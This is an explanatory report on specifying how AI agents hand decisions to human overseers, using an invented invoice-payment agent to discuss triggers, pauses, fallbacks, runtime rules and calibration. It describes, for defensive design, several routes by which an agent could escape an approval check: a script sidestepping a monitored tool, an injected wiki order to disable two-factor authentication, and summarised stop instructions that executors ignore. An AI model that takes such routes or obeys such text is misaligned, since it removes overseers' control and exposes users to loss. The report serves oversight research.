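# Specifying how autonomous AI agents hand control to human overseers

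## What is a handoff, and what does a specification of one contain?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, without a human choosing each step. In a handoff, the agent passes a decision, or the whole task, to an overseer, the person with the authority to approve, change, stop or take over its work. Much of the literature calls this escalation. A handoff specification sets out in advance when the agent must stop, who receives the request, what that person is told and may decide, what happens if nobody answers, and how work resumes. Companies that run agents already make these choices, but Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) observe in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* that most teams write them into the code of a particular product, so a review in a ticketing tool looks quite different from a review in a document platform.

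### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with software called a runtime, or harness, which gives the model its task and a list of tools, reads its output, and runs any tool calls it finds there. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a payment function with an account number and an amount. The runtime adds the result of the call to the text the model receives next, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the runtime reaches some limit. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest recent gains in reliability came from changing this surrounding software without changing the model. They count approval gates among the software's design dimensions.

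For handoffs the important consequence is that the model can propose a payment but cannot make one. Between the proposal and the payment there is a moment in which the runtime can hold the call and ask a person. (This assumes that payments go through a tool the runtime recognises. An agent with a general tool for running code might reach the bank by a script that looks like any other.)

For example, an agent might pay a company's suppliers. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier in the vendor file and calls the payment tool. It then reaches a $48,000 invoice from a supplier the company has used for years, but the bank details differ from those on file. The supplier may have changed banks, but an invoice from a fraudster who had broken into the supplier's email would look the same. Money sent to the wrong account is hard to get back.

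### Four things called "human in the loop"

People use "human in the loop" for almost any kind of human involvement in an agent's work. The documentation for UiPath's *uip agent escalation*, a command in a commercial automation product, applies it to approval, clarification and review alike. Human factors researchers use the term more strictly. *Beyond Levels of Automation* reserves "in the loop" for people who directly control a system and "on the loop" for people who supervise it. Neither phrase specifies who starts the exchange or who is in charge once it ends, and a specification needs to state both.

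When an agent asks a clarifying question, it starts the exchange and keeps control throughout. The user supplies a fact or a preference, such as which department's budget to charge. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for messages from agents to people. It divides clarifying questions into "clarification", where the person picks between options, and "solicitation", where the person provides something missing, such as a file or a password.

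An approval request also comes from the agent's side, either because the model requests it or because the runtime holds a call. Authority over one proposed action, such as a payment, passes to the overseer. The agent keeps authority over the rest of the task and continues once the overseer decides.

In a takeover, the overseer continues the task in the agent's place, and either side can start it. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, allows both kinds of takeover. An expert watching the agent live can take control if they spot a critical error or a potentially irreversible step. The agent can also call a special tool, stating why it needs help and with what, and the expert then performs that step. In both cases, the agent continues from the state in which the expert left the software. An accounts department might prefer that the agent never gets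 the case back, so the rule has to specify whether the agent resumes the task.

A human triggers an emergency stop, which halts the work without handing the task to anyone. If the agent was halfway through a batch of payments, someone has to find out which ones went through.

Approval requests and takeovers are handoffs. A clarifying question ordinarily is not, because it transfers no authority, and neither is an emergency stop, because it transfers no task. But the answer to a clarifying question can also authorize an action, as when answering "Which of these two accounts should I pay?" releases $48,000. In a worked example from Liang and colleagues, an agent repairing a web service cannot tell which of two configuration files is active. It sends an engineer a clarification request, he clicks the button for the production file, and the agent patches production. Only the later restart is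 treated as needing permission. A specification would do better to classify a request by what the agent will do once it has the answer.

### The eight parts

A specification for the invoice agent might contain the following rules. The names and figures are invented for the example.

| Part | Rule for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The bank details differ from the vendor file and the amount exceeds $5,000 |
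| Pause | The runtime holds this payment and any change to the supplier's file; other invoices proceed |
| Recipient | The accounts manager, or her deputy when she is away |
| Handoff record | The proposed payment, both sets of bank details, the invoice and its covering email, the reason for stopping |
| Permitted decisions | Pay the new account, pay the old one, reject, hold for a phone check, take over the case |
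| Time limit and fallback | Four working hours; then the request goes to the finance director and the money stays put |
| Resumption | The runtime confirms that the invoice is still unpaid and unaltered, then makes exactly the approved payment |
| Log | Who decided what, when, on what information and why |

The trigger is the condition that starts a handoff. Without one, the agent pays the forged invoice, unless a cautious developer has made it ask about everything. Liang and colleagues propose three triggers: the probability of the agent's next action falls below a threshold, the action is flagged as irreversible (such as transferring funds), or the agent loops or runs out of steps. None fits the invoice especially well. A flag on transfers would catch it, but would also catch every routine payment. A probability threshold might miss it, since a forged invoice can be legible and the next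 step obvious.

If a trigger fires but the agent doesn't pause, the manager only gets a notification, and the payment can go out before they finish reading it. The pause also has to come early enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, warns that approval prompts can arrive after the decision that mattered. For example, if the invoice agent updates the vendor file with the new bank details before it prepares the payment, the details will match and the trigger won't fire.

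If the specification names no recipient, the request may go to a shared channel that nobody watches, or to whoever launched the agent, who may have no authority over payments. *A2H* proposes a "Human Card", a directory entry listing a person's role, areas of competence, contact channels and current availability, which the agent searches as it would search for a tool. Authority to approve is another tag on the card, so if the directory were out of date, the agent would send the $48,000 request to someone who had since changed jobs.

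The handoff record is what the overseer has to go on. Leave it out, and the manager sees a familiar supplier, a plausible amount and an approve button, with no sign of the changed account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a minimum of five items:

- the original task, word for word
- a summary of progress, including failed attempts
- the reason for stopping, with evidence
- the saved state from which work can resume
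- suggested next steps, marked as suggestions

The list suits a takeover better than an approval request, because the exact action awaiting approval is not an item of its own.

Permitted decisions matter most when neither approving nor denying a request is right. The manager may know that the company owes the $48,000 and still distrust the account number. If she can only allow or deny the payment, denying it leaves a genuine supplier unpaid and the agent without instructions. Giving overseers more options can create another problem. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an agent proposes a customer credit above a policy limit, and a reviewer changes the amount. The new amount crosses a second limit, so the case also goes to another reviewer. The specification therefore has to include the limits of the overseer's authority.

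A specification needs a time limit and a fallback in case the overseer doesn't respond, for example because they are on holiday. Without a time limit, the request waits indefinitely. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal that anyone may post to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard), counts an agent that stalls without notifying anybody among the failures to prevent. With a time limit but no fallback, the outcome depends on how the programmer handled timeouts, and the agent could proceed without an answer. The specification also needs to distinguish a lack of response from a refusal to decide. A manager who declines to decide because the supplier is her brother-in-law has alerted the company to a conflict of interest, yet Shahid and colleagues note that in home-made systems such an abstention may be indistinguishable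 from a timeout.

Resuming after a handoff can require more than continuing from where the agent stopped, which is easy to overlook. Liang and colleagues describe how the system saves the agent's state, suspends the process, and, when the reply arrives, restores the state and inserts the answer into the model's input. Hours may have passed, and a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime. If the agent then picks up exactly where it stopped, it will pay the invoice again.

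The log lets people review the decision later. If it records only a click on "approve" and the account proves fraudulent, an auditor cannot tell whether the manager phoned the supplier first. Shahid and colleagues' main criticism of current practice is that systems often keep the final text of a human's edit but not the change or the reason for it. Without the reasons, the company also loses evidence about whether its $5,000 threshold is right, since a run of approvals with good reasons would be grounds for changing it.

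### Three kinds of specification

People use the word "specification" for quite different documents in this field, and an argument about one often passes for an argument about another.

One kind of specification is a rule for the model's behaviour, which developers write into its instructions or train into it. For example, a rule might require the model to get approval before paying an account that differs from the one in the vendor file. The model can apply the purpose of such a rule to situations that nobody listed. However, the rule works only when the model follows it, and it cannot ensure that a manager responds to a request for approval.

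A message format fixes the fields of a request and a reply so that one vendor's agent can use another vendor's approval screen. *A2H* is mostly a message format, though it also includes triggers. The protocol from Shahid and colleagues defines approval, rejection, override, abstention, escalation, handoff and pause as separate events in a shared log. They place it alongside two protocols already in use, MCP (which connects agents to tools and data) and A2A (which connects agents to one another), and argue that neither defines what a human approval is. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), another Internet-Draft, has a narrower scope and records human interactions on top of existing task protocols.

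This work is at an early stage. Shahid and colleagues describe their version 0.2 as fit for experiments and early pilots but not yet for formal claims of conformance. Liang and colleagues support their proposal with a single simulated server fault and a comparison table that contains no measurements. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls agent-to-human escalation a pattern and not a settled protocol, which seems right. A message format also doesn't settle the hardest choice, which is when to send a request, so an agent could format every request correctly and still never send one about the $48,000 invoice.

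Legal and technical standards address organisations. They can require that a human be able to intervene, or that a company test whether one can, without specifying how messages should be worded. For example, the draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023) defines a transfer of control but does not specify who or what should be in charge. Whether such a document binds anybody depends on a law, a contract or a certificate that refers to it.

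### Earlier ideas: levels of automation and mixed initiative

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces work on it back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level five, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. In this report's terms, the two levels differ in their fallback.

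Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, found a single scale too coarse, so they separated four functions that designers can each automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The invoice agent, for example, can read and compare documents entirely alone but still need a person to decide whether to pay. They also stressed that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. The accounts manager, who used to pay invoices, now judges the unusual ones and gets less daily practice at recognising an ordinary one.

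*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for today's agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take control of the work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may have no means of taking over directly. An approver deals only with blockers and consequential actions, and an observer has only an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A specification is therefore worth writing even for a very capable model, because the model can still run under a rule that it must ask. But a level alone is not a full specification, because it doesn't include a recipient, record or time limit. One agent may also need several levels at once, since the company might let it pay a $90 stationery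 bill unsupervised while supervising other actions.

The other inheritance is the mixed-initiative interface, in which either the software or the user can take the next step. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, built his account around LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or went ahead and opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting is worth

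*p* · u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(act, unwanted)

and asking is worth

*p* · u(ask, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(ask, unwanted).

Asking instead of acting loses *a* = u(act, wanted) − u(ask, wanted) in utility if the action is wanted, and gains *b* = u(ask, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted) if it is unwanted. The two choices have equal expected utility when the probability that the action is wanted is *p*\* = *b* / (*a* + *b*). The program should act above *p*\*, ask between *p*\* and a second, lower threshold, and do nothing below that.

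Suppose a question takes $20 of the manager's time and a payment to a fraudster loses the full $48,000. Then *a* is 20, *b* is 47,980, and *p*\* is about 99.96 per cent. The agent should ask whenever the chance of fraud exceeds one in 2,400. This assumes the manager catches every forgery she is asked about. If she catches half, the break-even chance rises to one in 1,200, and the case for asking about a changed bank account is still strong.

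Horvitz also gave LookOut a fallback. If the user ignored its question, it waited for a time that depended on *p*, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This left nobody worse off than before the email arrived, but a supplier waiting for $48,000 would be worse off if the same fallback left the payment unmade.

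## When should an agent stop, and what makes it stop?

Horvitz's calculation needs the probability that the user wants an action. Developers can't observe that probability directly, so they instead write triggers based on facts that software can look up or judgements that a model can make. These triggers fall roughly into seven kinds.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a list of actions that always need approval. For ChatGPT Wallet, a feature through which OpenAI's assistant can buy things for a user, the only action on the list is payment. Before every payment, according to OpenAI's *Notes de version*, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with a biometric check such as a face scan. A list works no matter how confident the model is, but it misses any harmful action left off it. If the invoice agent's list contains only "pay", the agent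 can still replace the bank details in the vendor file without approval. The same list would also require approval for every payment, including the $90 stationery bill.

A numeric limit lets the stationery bill through. It detects size and nothing else, so a forger who knows about a $5,000 limit can send ten invoices for $4,800. (It also needs a unit. Some suppliers may bill in yen.)

Other triggers stop the agent before it takes an action that nobody can undo. Someone has to label each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, but the right label often depends on circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and a scheduled payment can be cancelled before it goes out. This kind of trigger also misses reversible steps that prepare an irreversible one. For example, someone can reverse a change to a vendor's bank details, but that is little help once a payment has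 gone to the new account.

An agent may lack the authority for an action that is otherwise harmless. To detect this, the runtime compares the action with a record of permissions and stops the agent when an approval is absent, has expired or covers a different action. This check doesn't catch the forged invoice, because the agent is authorized to pay this supplier.

Unclear intent is harder to check with ordinary code. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, asks them to lean towards confirming before a consequential action when an instruction seems at odds with what the user otherwise wants, when the user may have made a slip such as leaving out a "not", or when it is unclear where an instruction came from. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security steps on a company wiki, and the page includes an order to switch off two-factor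 authentication. The assistant should ask the user before doing so. A trigger based on unclear intent misses requests that are clear but wrong, including good forgeries.

An anomaly trigger stops the agent when an action looks unusual compared with past ones. It catches the changed bank account, and would catch a supplier whose bills had suddenly tripled. It can't catch a fraud that has been running since the supplier's first invoice, because then the fraud is the normal pattern. It also stops the agent for harmless changes, such as a supplier switching banks.

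Finally, an agent can stop when its model signals uncertainty. This is the only trigger that can respond to something nobody anticipated, such as a covering email that doesn't sound like the supplier. It fails whenever the model is confident but wrong, and how often that happens is a large, separate question.

The triggers also need different tests:

| Trigger | A test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
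| Listed action | Call each listed tool in a test system, then try to get the same effect another way, for example with a script |
| Numeric limit | Submit amounts just below, at and above the limit, in several currencies, and one bill split into parts |
| Irreversibility | Carry out each action labelled reversible on a copy of the system, then try to undo it |
| Missing authority | Supply approvals that are absent, out of date or issued for another invoice |
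| Unclear intent | Write each instruction in a clear and an ambiguous version; the agent should ask only about the second |
| Anomaly | Replay last year's invoices with some forgeries mixed in; count missed forgeries and needless stops |
| Declared doubt | Give the model cases with known answers, several times each, and compare its doubts with its errors |

Needless stops deserve as much attention as misses. A trigger that holds every payment would pass any test made up only of forgeries.

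### Three triggers in pseudocode

For the invoice agent, three triggers might look like this:

```
TRIGGER 1: changed account
BEFORE the agent pays an invoice or edits a supplier's bank details
IF   the account differs from the one a person last verified
AND  the invoice is for more than $5,000
THEN hold the action and ask the accounts manager

TRIGGER 2: running total
BEFORE the agent makes any payment
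IF   no person has verified the account
AND  this payment plus all earlier payments to it exceed $5,000
THEN hold the payment and ask the accounts manager

TRIGGER 3: declared doubt
BEFORE the agent makes any payment
ASK  the model whether the invoice, order and email agree
IF   the answer is anything but "yes", or no answer arrives
THEN hold the payment and ask the accounts manager
```

The first trigger compares the bank account with the one a person last verified, rather than the one in the vendor file, which the agent can edit. The second trigger lets the first of the ten $4,800 invoices through and stops the agent at the second, which brings the total to $9,600. A forger with ten bank accounts would still collect $48,000, so the company might want to count by supplier as well.

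In the third trigger, a missing answer counts as doubt, so that a payment isn't approved just because the model crashed. This trigger is harder to test than the others because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, whereas comparing two account numbers always gives the same result.

### AgentSpec, a language for runtime rules

Somebody has to turn such rules into a form that a runtime can execute. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this. Their own example is an agent asked to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also know other Bobs, so the rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. The first invoice trigger, for payments, would look like this in the same language:

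```
rule @changed_account
trigger pay_invoice
check
  !account_verified_by_person
  amount_over_5000
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Each line under "check" names a short function, usually written in Python, that returns true or false. The rule applies only if all of them return true.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a widely used toolkit for making agents. AgentSpec intercepts the LangChain function that moves an agent from one step to the next. When the model proposes a call to the payment tool, AgentSpec looks for rules with that trigger and runs their checks on the user's instruction, the steps so far and the proposed action. If all of a rule's checks return true, AgentSpec carries out the action listed under "enforce" before the tool can run. Otherwise, the rule does nothing. Here the action is to ask the user. A rule can also stop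 the agent, run a prepared action instead, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan again. Other triggers fire when the agent's surroundings change or when the agent is about to finish.

The language covers the trigger and the pause well, but little else that a handoff needs. The instruction to ask the user does not let the developer specify a recipient, a deadline or a handoff record. The user can only permit or refuse, and in the formal definition a refusal ends the agent's current task. If an accounts manager rejected one payment, the agent would therefore also stop processing the rest of the batch, unless the developer had made each invoice a separate task.

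To test the rules, Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software. They report that the rules caught more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions. Their results by category add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79 per cent. The rules flagged none of the 58 attempts in two categories, but the agent's code in those cases did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding these attempts gives 91 per cent, which is presumably the source of the reported figure. The rules did badly in one category, flagging only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a program takes to run.

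The researchers then acted as the user and reviewed the 333 programs the rules had stopped. They let 58 run because the code could do no harm. So about one stop in six was unnecessary, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be dangerous. The share could be much higher in ordinary work, where most actions are fine.

The second test used an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, it completed some dangerous tasks in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79 per cent of those involving breaking or dropping things. With rules, it completed no dangerous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In a third test, on self-driving software, the rules prevented traffic violations in all eight scenarios.

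Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing. Their tests are good evidence that the language can express the rules and that the runtime enforces them, but much weaker evidence that a developer without those descriptions would think of the right rules.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the robot arm, 95.6 per cent of the stops these rules triggered were justified (precision), and the rules caught 71.0 per cent of dangerous cases (recall). Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.6 per cent as the share of risky cases caught, which is inconsistent with that recall. When told to prevent dangerous pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For the programming agent, its rules protected the configuration files in its examples but not similar ones. A person writing rules in a hurry could easily make both mistakes.

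The checks take under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds per task for the programming agent, so the only significant delay is the wait for a person.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

AgentSpec works from outside the model, but a developer can also train the model itself to stop at the right moments. The Model Spec sets out the behavior OpenAI is aiming for. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025, in response to the release of ChatGPT Agent and related research. This section describes the rules in the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026, but its summaries of the revisions mention no change to these principles.

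The central idea is a "scope of autonomy", an agreement between user and model about which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. Once the user agrees, it can choose flights and a hotel without checking each choice with the user. It must ask before going beyond the scope, even when the extra step looks plainly good for the user.

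Every scope also includes a shutdown timer. When the timer expires, the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. This guards against forgotten agents continuing to run. Some activities, including hacking, deception and starting further agents, are off limits unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorize them.

OpenAI says a model should look for a less drastic way to do the job, make backups or try a dry run before taking an irreversible action, but it has no flat rule that the model must always ask first. If asked to delete old promotional emails, the model should offer to archive them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. A simple runtime rule can hold an action but can't generate a better one. For the $48,000 invoice, the less drastic step might be to prepare the payment without sending it.

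The document also discourages asking too often. OpenAI warns that if the scope is so narrow that trivial actions need confirmation, users may get into the habit of confirming everything. Models should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and skip needless questions. But they should also err on the side of caution when goals are unclear and mistakes would be irreversible. The document gives no numerical threshold for when caution should take priority, so two models could behave quite differently and both arguably be following the rules.

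A different rule may matter more for the invoice agent, which is that text from tools or quoted documents carries no authority by default. If a supplier's email reads "please update our bank details", the model should treat this as information about what the supplier wants, not as an order. In October 2025 OpenAI added that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, provided this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Someone who tells an agent to pay the company's invoices presumably wants it to use the amounts printed on them, but an agent that assumes they also want it to accept a new account number could end up paying a forger.

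OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a partly structured format, with fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce it. Enforcing the parts of the agreement that a program can check would then no longer depend on the model.

### Where a rule can live

A company can put the rule "ask before paying a changed account" in the prompt, the model's training, the runtime or the service the agent acts on, and each offers a different kind of assurance.

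A stopping rule in the prompt is the easiest kind to write and change, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. The model usually complies with it, though an instruction given at the start of a long task might be gone by the end. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts parts of conversations that grow too long for the model to process, and that users may not know which parts are still available to it.

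A stopping rule trained into a model applies in every product that uses the model, but training does not guarantee that the model will follow the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A company that rents a model can measure how often the model stops on test invoices, but it has to measure again whenever the supplier updates the model.

If a call goes through the runtime's check and the check returns true, the runtime can guarantee that the call does not run until someone permits it. But the check may be wrong, as it was for the side-channel programs, or the action may take a route that the runtime doesn't monitor, such as a script. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes one specification for a whole application, covering what each agent may do and where work pauses for a person, with software between the agents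 and their tools to enforce it. It aims to keep safety from depending on any agent's self-restraint, though the prototype demonstrates only selected parts of the design. The paper also describes existing systems that help close off unmonitored routes, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in a sandbox and restricts their access to files, credentials and networks.

The service that receives an agent's request ultimately determines whether it goes through. A bank that requires a second signature for payments to new accounts will refuse a transfer without one, whether the agent used the payment tool, a script or a browser. This works only if the agent can't supply the second signature itself, so it matters what the agent can access. OpenAI says that checkout in ChatGPT Wallet uses a substitute payment credential and the agent never sees the real card details, so it can't copy the card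 number and use it elsewhere.

But a service has little information about the task. The bank hasn't seen the purchase order or the covering email, so it can't tell a genuine change of account from a forged one. Some websites may also reject purchases by agents, according to OpenAI's *Release notes*, and a user's approval does not by itself confirm an order. So after an approval, the runtime still has to check whether the payment happened.

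The invoice agent should have checks in several places. The bank should require a second signature for new accounts, and the runtime should compare each account with the verified one. The company can also prompt the model to report anything else that looks odd. If a company can state a rule exactly, it should enforce that rule outside the model, because relying on the model's judgement gains little and, in this case, could lose $48,000.

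### When agents pass a rule on

Many systems divide a task among several agents, with one reading an invoice, another planning and a third making the payment. This delegation need not involve an overseer. The Model Spec requires a model that delegates to make sure its sub-agents work under the same scope. In practice, agents often pass work along as a summary, which can omit an instruction to stop.

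Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured how often this happens. They use "handoff" to mean what passes from one agent to the next. In each trial, a reviewer with access to all the documents identified a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a note for the next agent. Finally, an executor that could see the note but not the full policy chose an action. The main experiment had 1,296 trials with six model configurations, and the reviewer had spotted the problem in every trial.

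When the note carried the original stop over unchanged, no executor took a forbidden action. When the note-writer passed the unresolved approval on for somebody else to handle, 77 per cent of notes no longer expressed a binding stop, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 61 per cent of trials. Simulated repeated summarising left even more notes without a binding stop (97 per cent) but led to forbidden actions in fewer trials (32 per cent). The problem was often still visible in the note. In one example, the note still included the missing approval, but as a formality to complete later, and the executor asked to send the document.

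The researchers then took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. Without repair, executors chose a forbidden action 85 per cent of the time. The rate fell to zero after the researchers restored the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. In a related comparison, adding only the instruction to stop cut the rate from 81 per cent to zero, while adding only the missing condition cut it to 73 per cent. A note to the payment agent should therefore read "do not pay until the manager confirms the account", because "account not yet confirmed" may not stop the payment.

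Telling the executor to check for authorization worked almost as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6 per cent of runs. But the notes were still damaged, so another agent that read them without the same instruction could take a forbidden action. A company that checked only the final actions would not notice the damage.

These rates shouldn't be read as forecasts for real workplaces, because the tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions, and the repeated summaries came from a single response that simulated several stages. Sun and colleagues had also told the executor to trust the note and not to stop because of caveats alone, which makes a softened warning especially dangerous. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions in the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while the model listed as DS-V4-Pro, in its thinking mode, did so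 in 58 per cent of trials.

Still, the weakness comes from relying on prose to convey a rule, and there are remedies besides better prose. The authorization tests all changed what the executor read, without adding any mechanism to block the action itself. A runtime hold on payments to unverified accounts would stop the payment agent from sending the money even if a note described the manager's approval as a formality.

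## Can an agent tell when it needs a human?

The third invoice trigger stops the agent when its model flags a case as uncertain. This only helps if the model flags the cases it is about to get wrong, and recent tests suggest that it often won't.

### Confidence thresholds

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the decisions it makes with 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent should be correct. Suppose a calibrated invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices. It is 99 per cent confident about 700 of them, 95 per cent about 200, 80 per cent about 60 and 60 per cent about 40, so on average it will get 45 wrong if nobody checks. The company picks a threshold, and the runtime sends the manager every invoice below it. If she corrects every error she sees, the invented figures work out like this:

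| Ask if confidence is below | Requests | Needless requests (over-asking) | Errors nobody catches (under-asking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 29 |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 17 |
| 97% | 300 | 262 | 7 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 955 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 97 per cent catches ten more errors but adds 200 requests. At $20 a request, that is worth doing if the average error costs more than $400.

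If the model's confidence were 99 per cent for every invoice, all 45 errors would get past any of these thresholds. Its confidence has to be calibrated, and it also has to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. A model with 95.5 per cent confidence in every invoice would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't show which invoices to check.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant.

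*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) covers 1,140 short Python tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, without extended reasoning. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. If a model's confidence is consistently too high but still higher on the cases it gets right, a company can use past results to set the confidence threshold for handing over to a human, instead of treating the confidence as a literal probability of success.

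### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting such a threshold. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

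1. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks an option, and the software reads off the probability that the model gives to each.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from *N* past cases in which someone has labelled the right option. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. To keep failures to at most a share *ε* of new cases, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score *q* in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. It then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

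Say the invoice agent has nine past cases, and its model's probabilities for the right option were 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15. For a failure rate of 20 per cent, *q* is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60, and the threshold is 0.40. On a new invoice, the model gives 0.80 to "pay" and 0.17 to "hold". Only "pay" meets the threshold, so the agent pays. For a failure rate of 10 per cent, *q* is the ninth-lowest score, 0.85, and the threshold drops to 0.15. Both options now meet it, so the agent asks a human.

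This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. With probability 8/10 it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, which means that the right option is still in the set. (This holds on average over possible sets of past cases. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the guarantee would hold with 99 per cent probability for the set they had.)

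This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate; a worse model just asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2 asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, it asked in 86 per cent and still met the target for choosing the right plan.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a sequence by its worst step, the one at which the model gave the right option the lowest probability. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy foods according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The target success rate was 75 per cent, and the robot chose correct plans in 76 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 41 per cent without help. It asked for help at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method that reached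 the same success rate asked in every trial.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that would be hard to meet in an accounts department:

- **New cases resemble old ones.** A forger has every reason to send something that last year's invoices didn't include.
- **The person answers correctly.** Ren and colleagues assume this, and name human error as a subject for future work.
- **The model's text input describes the situation, and the chosen action succeeds.** In the kitchen trials, the robot picked the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed the task only 76 per cent of the time, below the 85 per cent target.

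The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, an agent can pay every forgery and still be right 99 per cent of the time. The break-even chance of fraud for the $48,000 payment is one in 2,400, and a stricter target needs more data, so the company would need at least 2,399 labelled cases to guarantee a failure rate that low. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list and the agent has to keep every option.

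Long tasks make this harder. Someone has to label whole sequences of correct steps, and over hundreds of steps even a good model will probably give the right option a low probability at least once. The threshold then falls, so the agent asks for help more often at every step. The supplier list, the tools or the model may also change in the meantime, and then the old cases no longer represent the new ones.

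### Learning to defer

KnowNo treats the person as always right. But if the accounts manager would do worse than the agent on some kind of case, asking her makes the outcome worse, however unsure the agent is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a system with the human's strengths and weaknesses in view, so that it passes on the cases the human is likely to handle better. They called this learning to defer. If every error costs the same and asking is free, the system should defer when

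P(human is right | *x*) > max P(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is the case and the right-hand side is the probability of the system's own best answer *y*.

Suppose the agent is 70 per cent sure how to code an expense for tax, and the manager gets such cases right 60 per cent of the time. The agent should go ahead. With the changed bank account, the agent may be 97 per cent sure that the invoice is genuine, but it should ask, because the manager can phone the supplier and be right 99.9 per cent of the time. An agent that asks only when it is less than 90 per cent sure would make the wrong choice in both cases.

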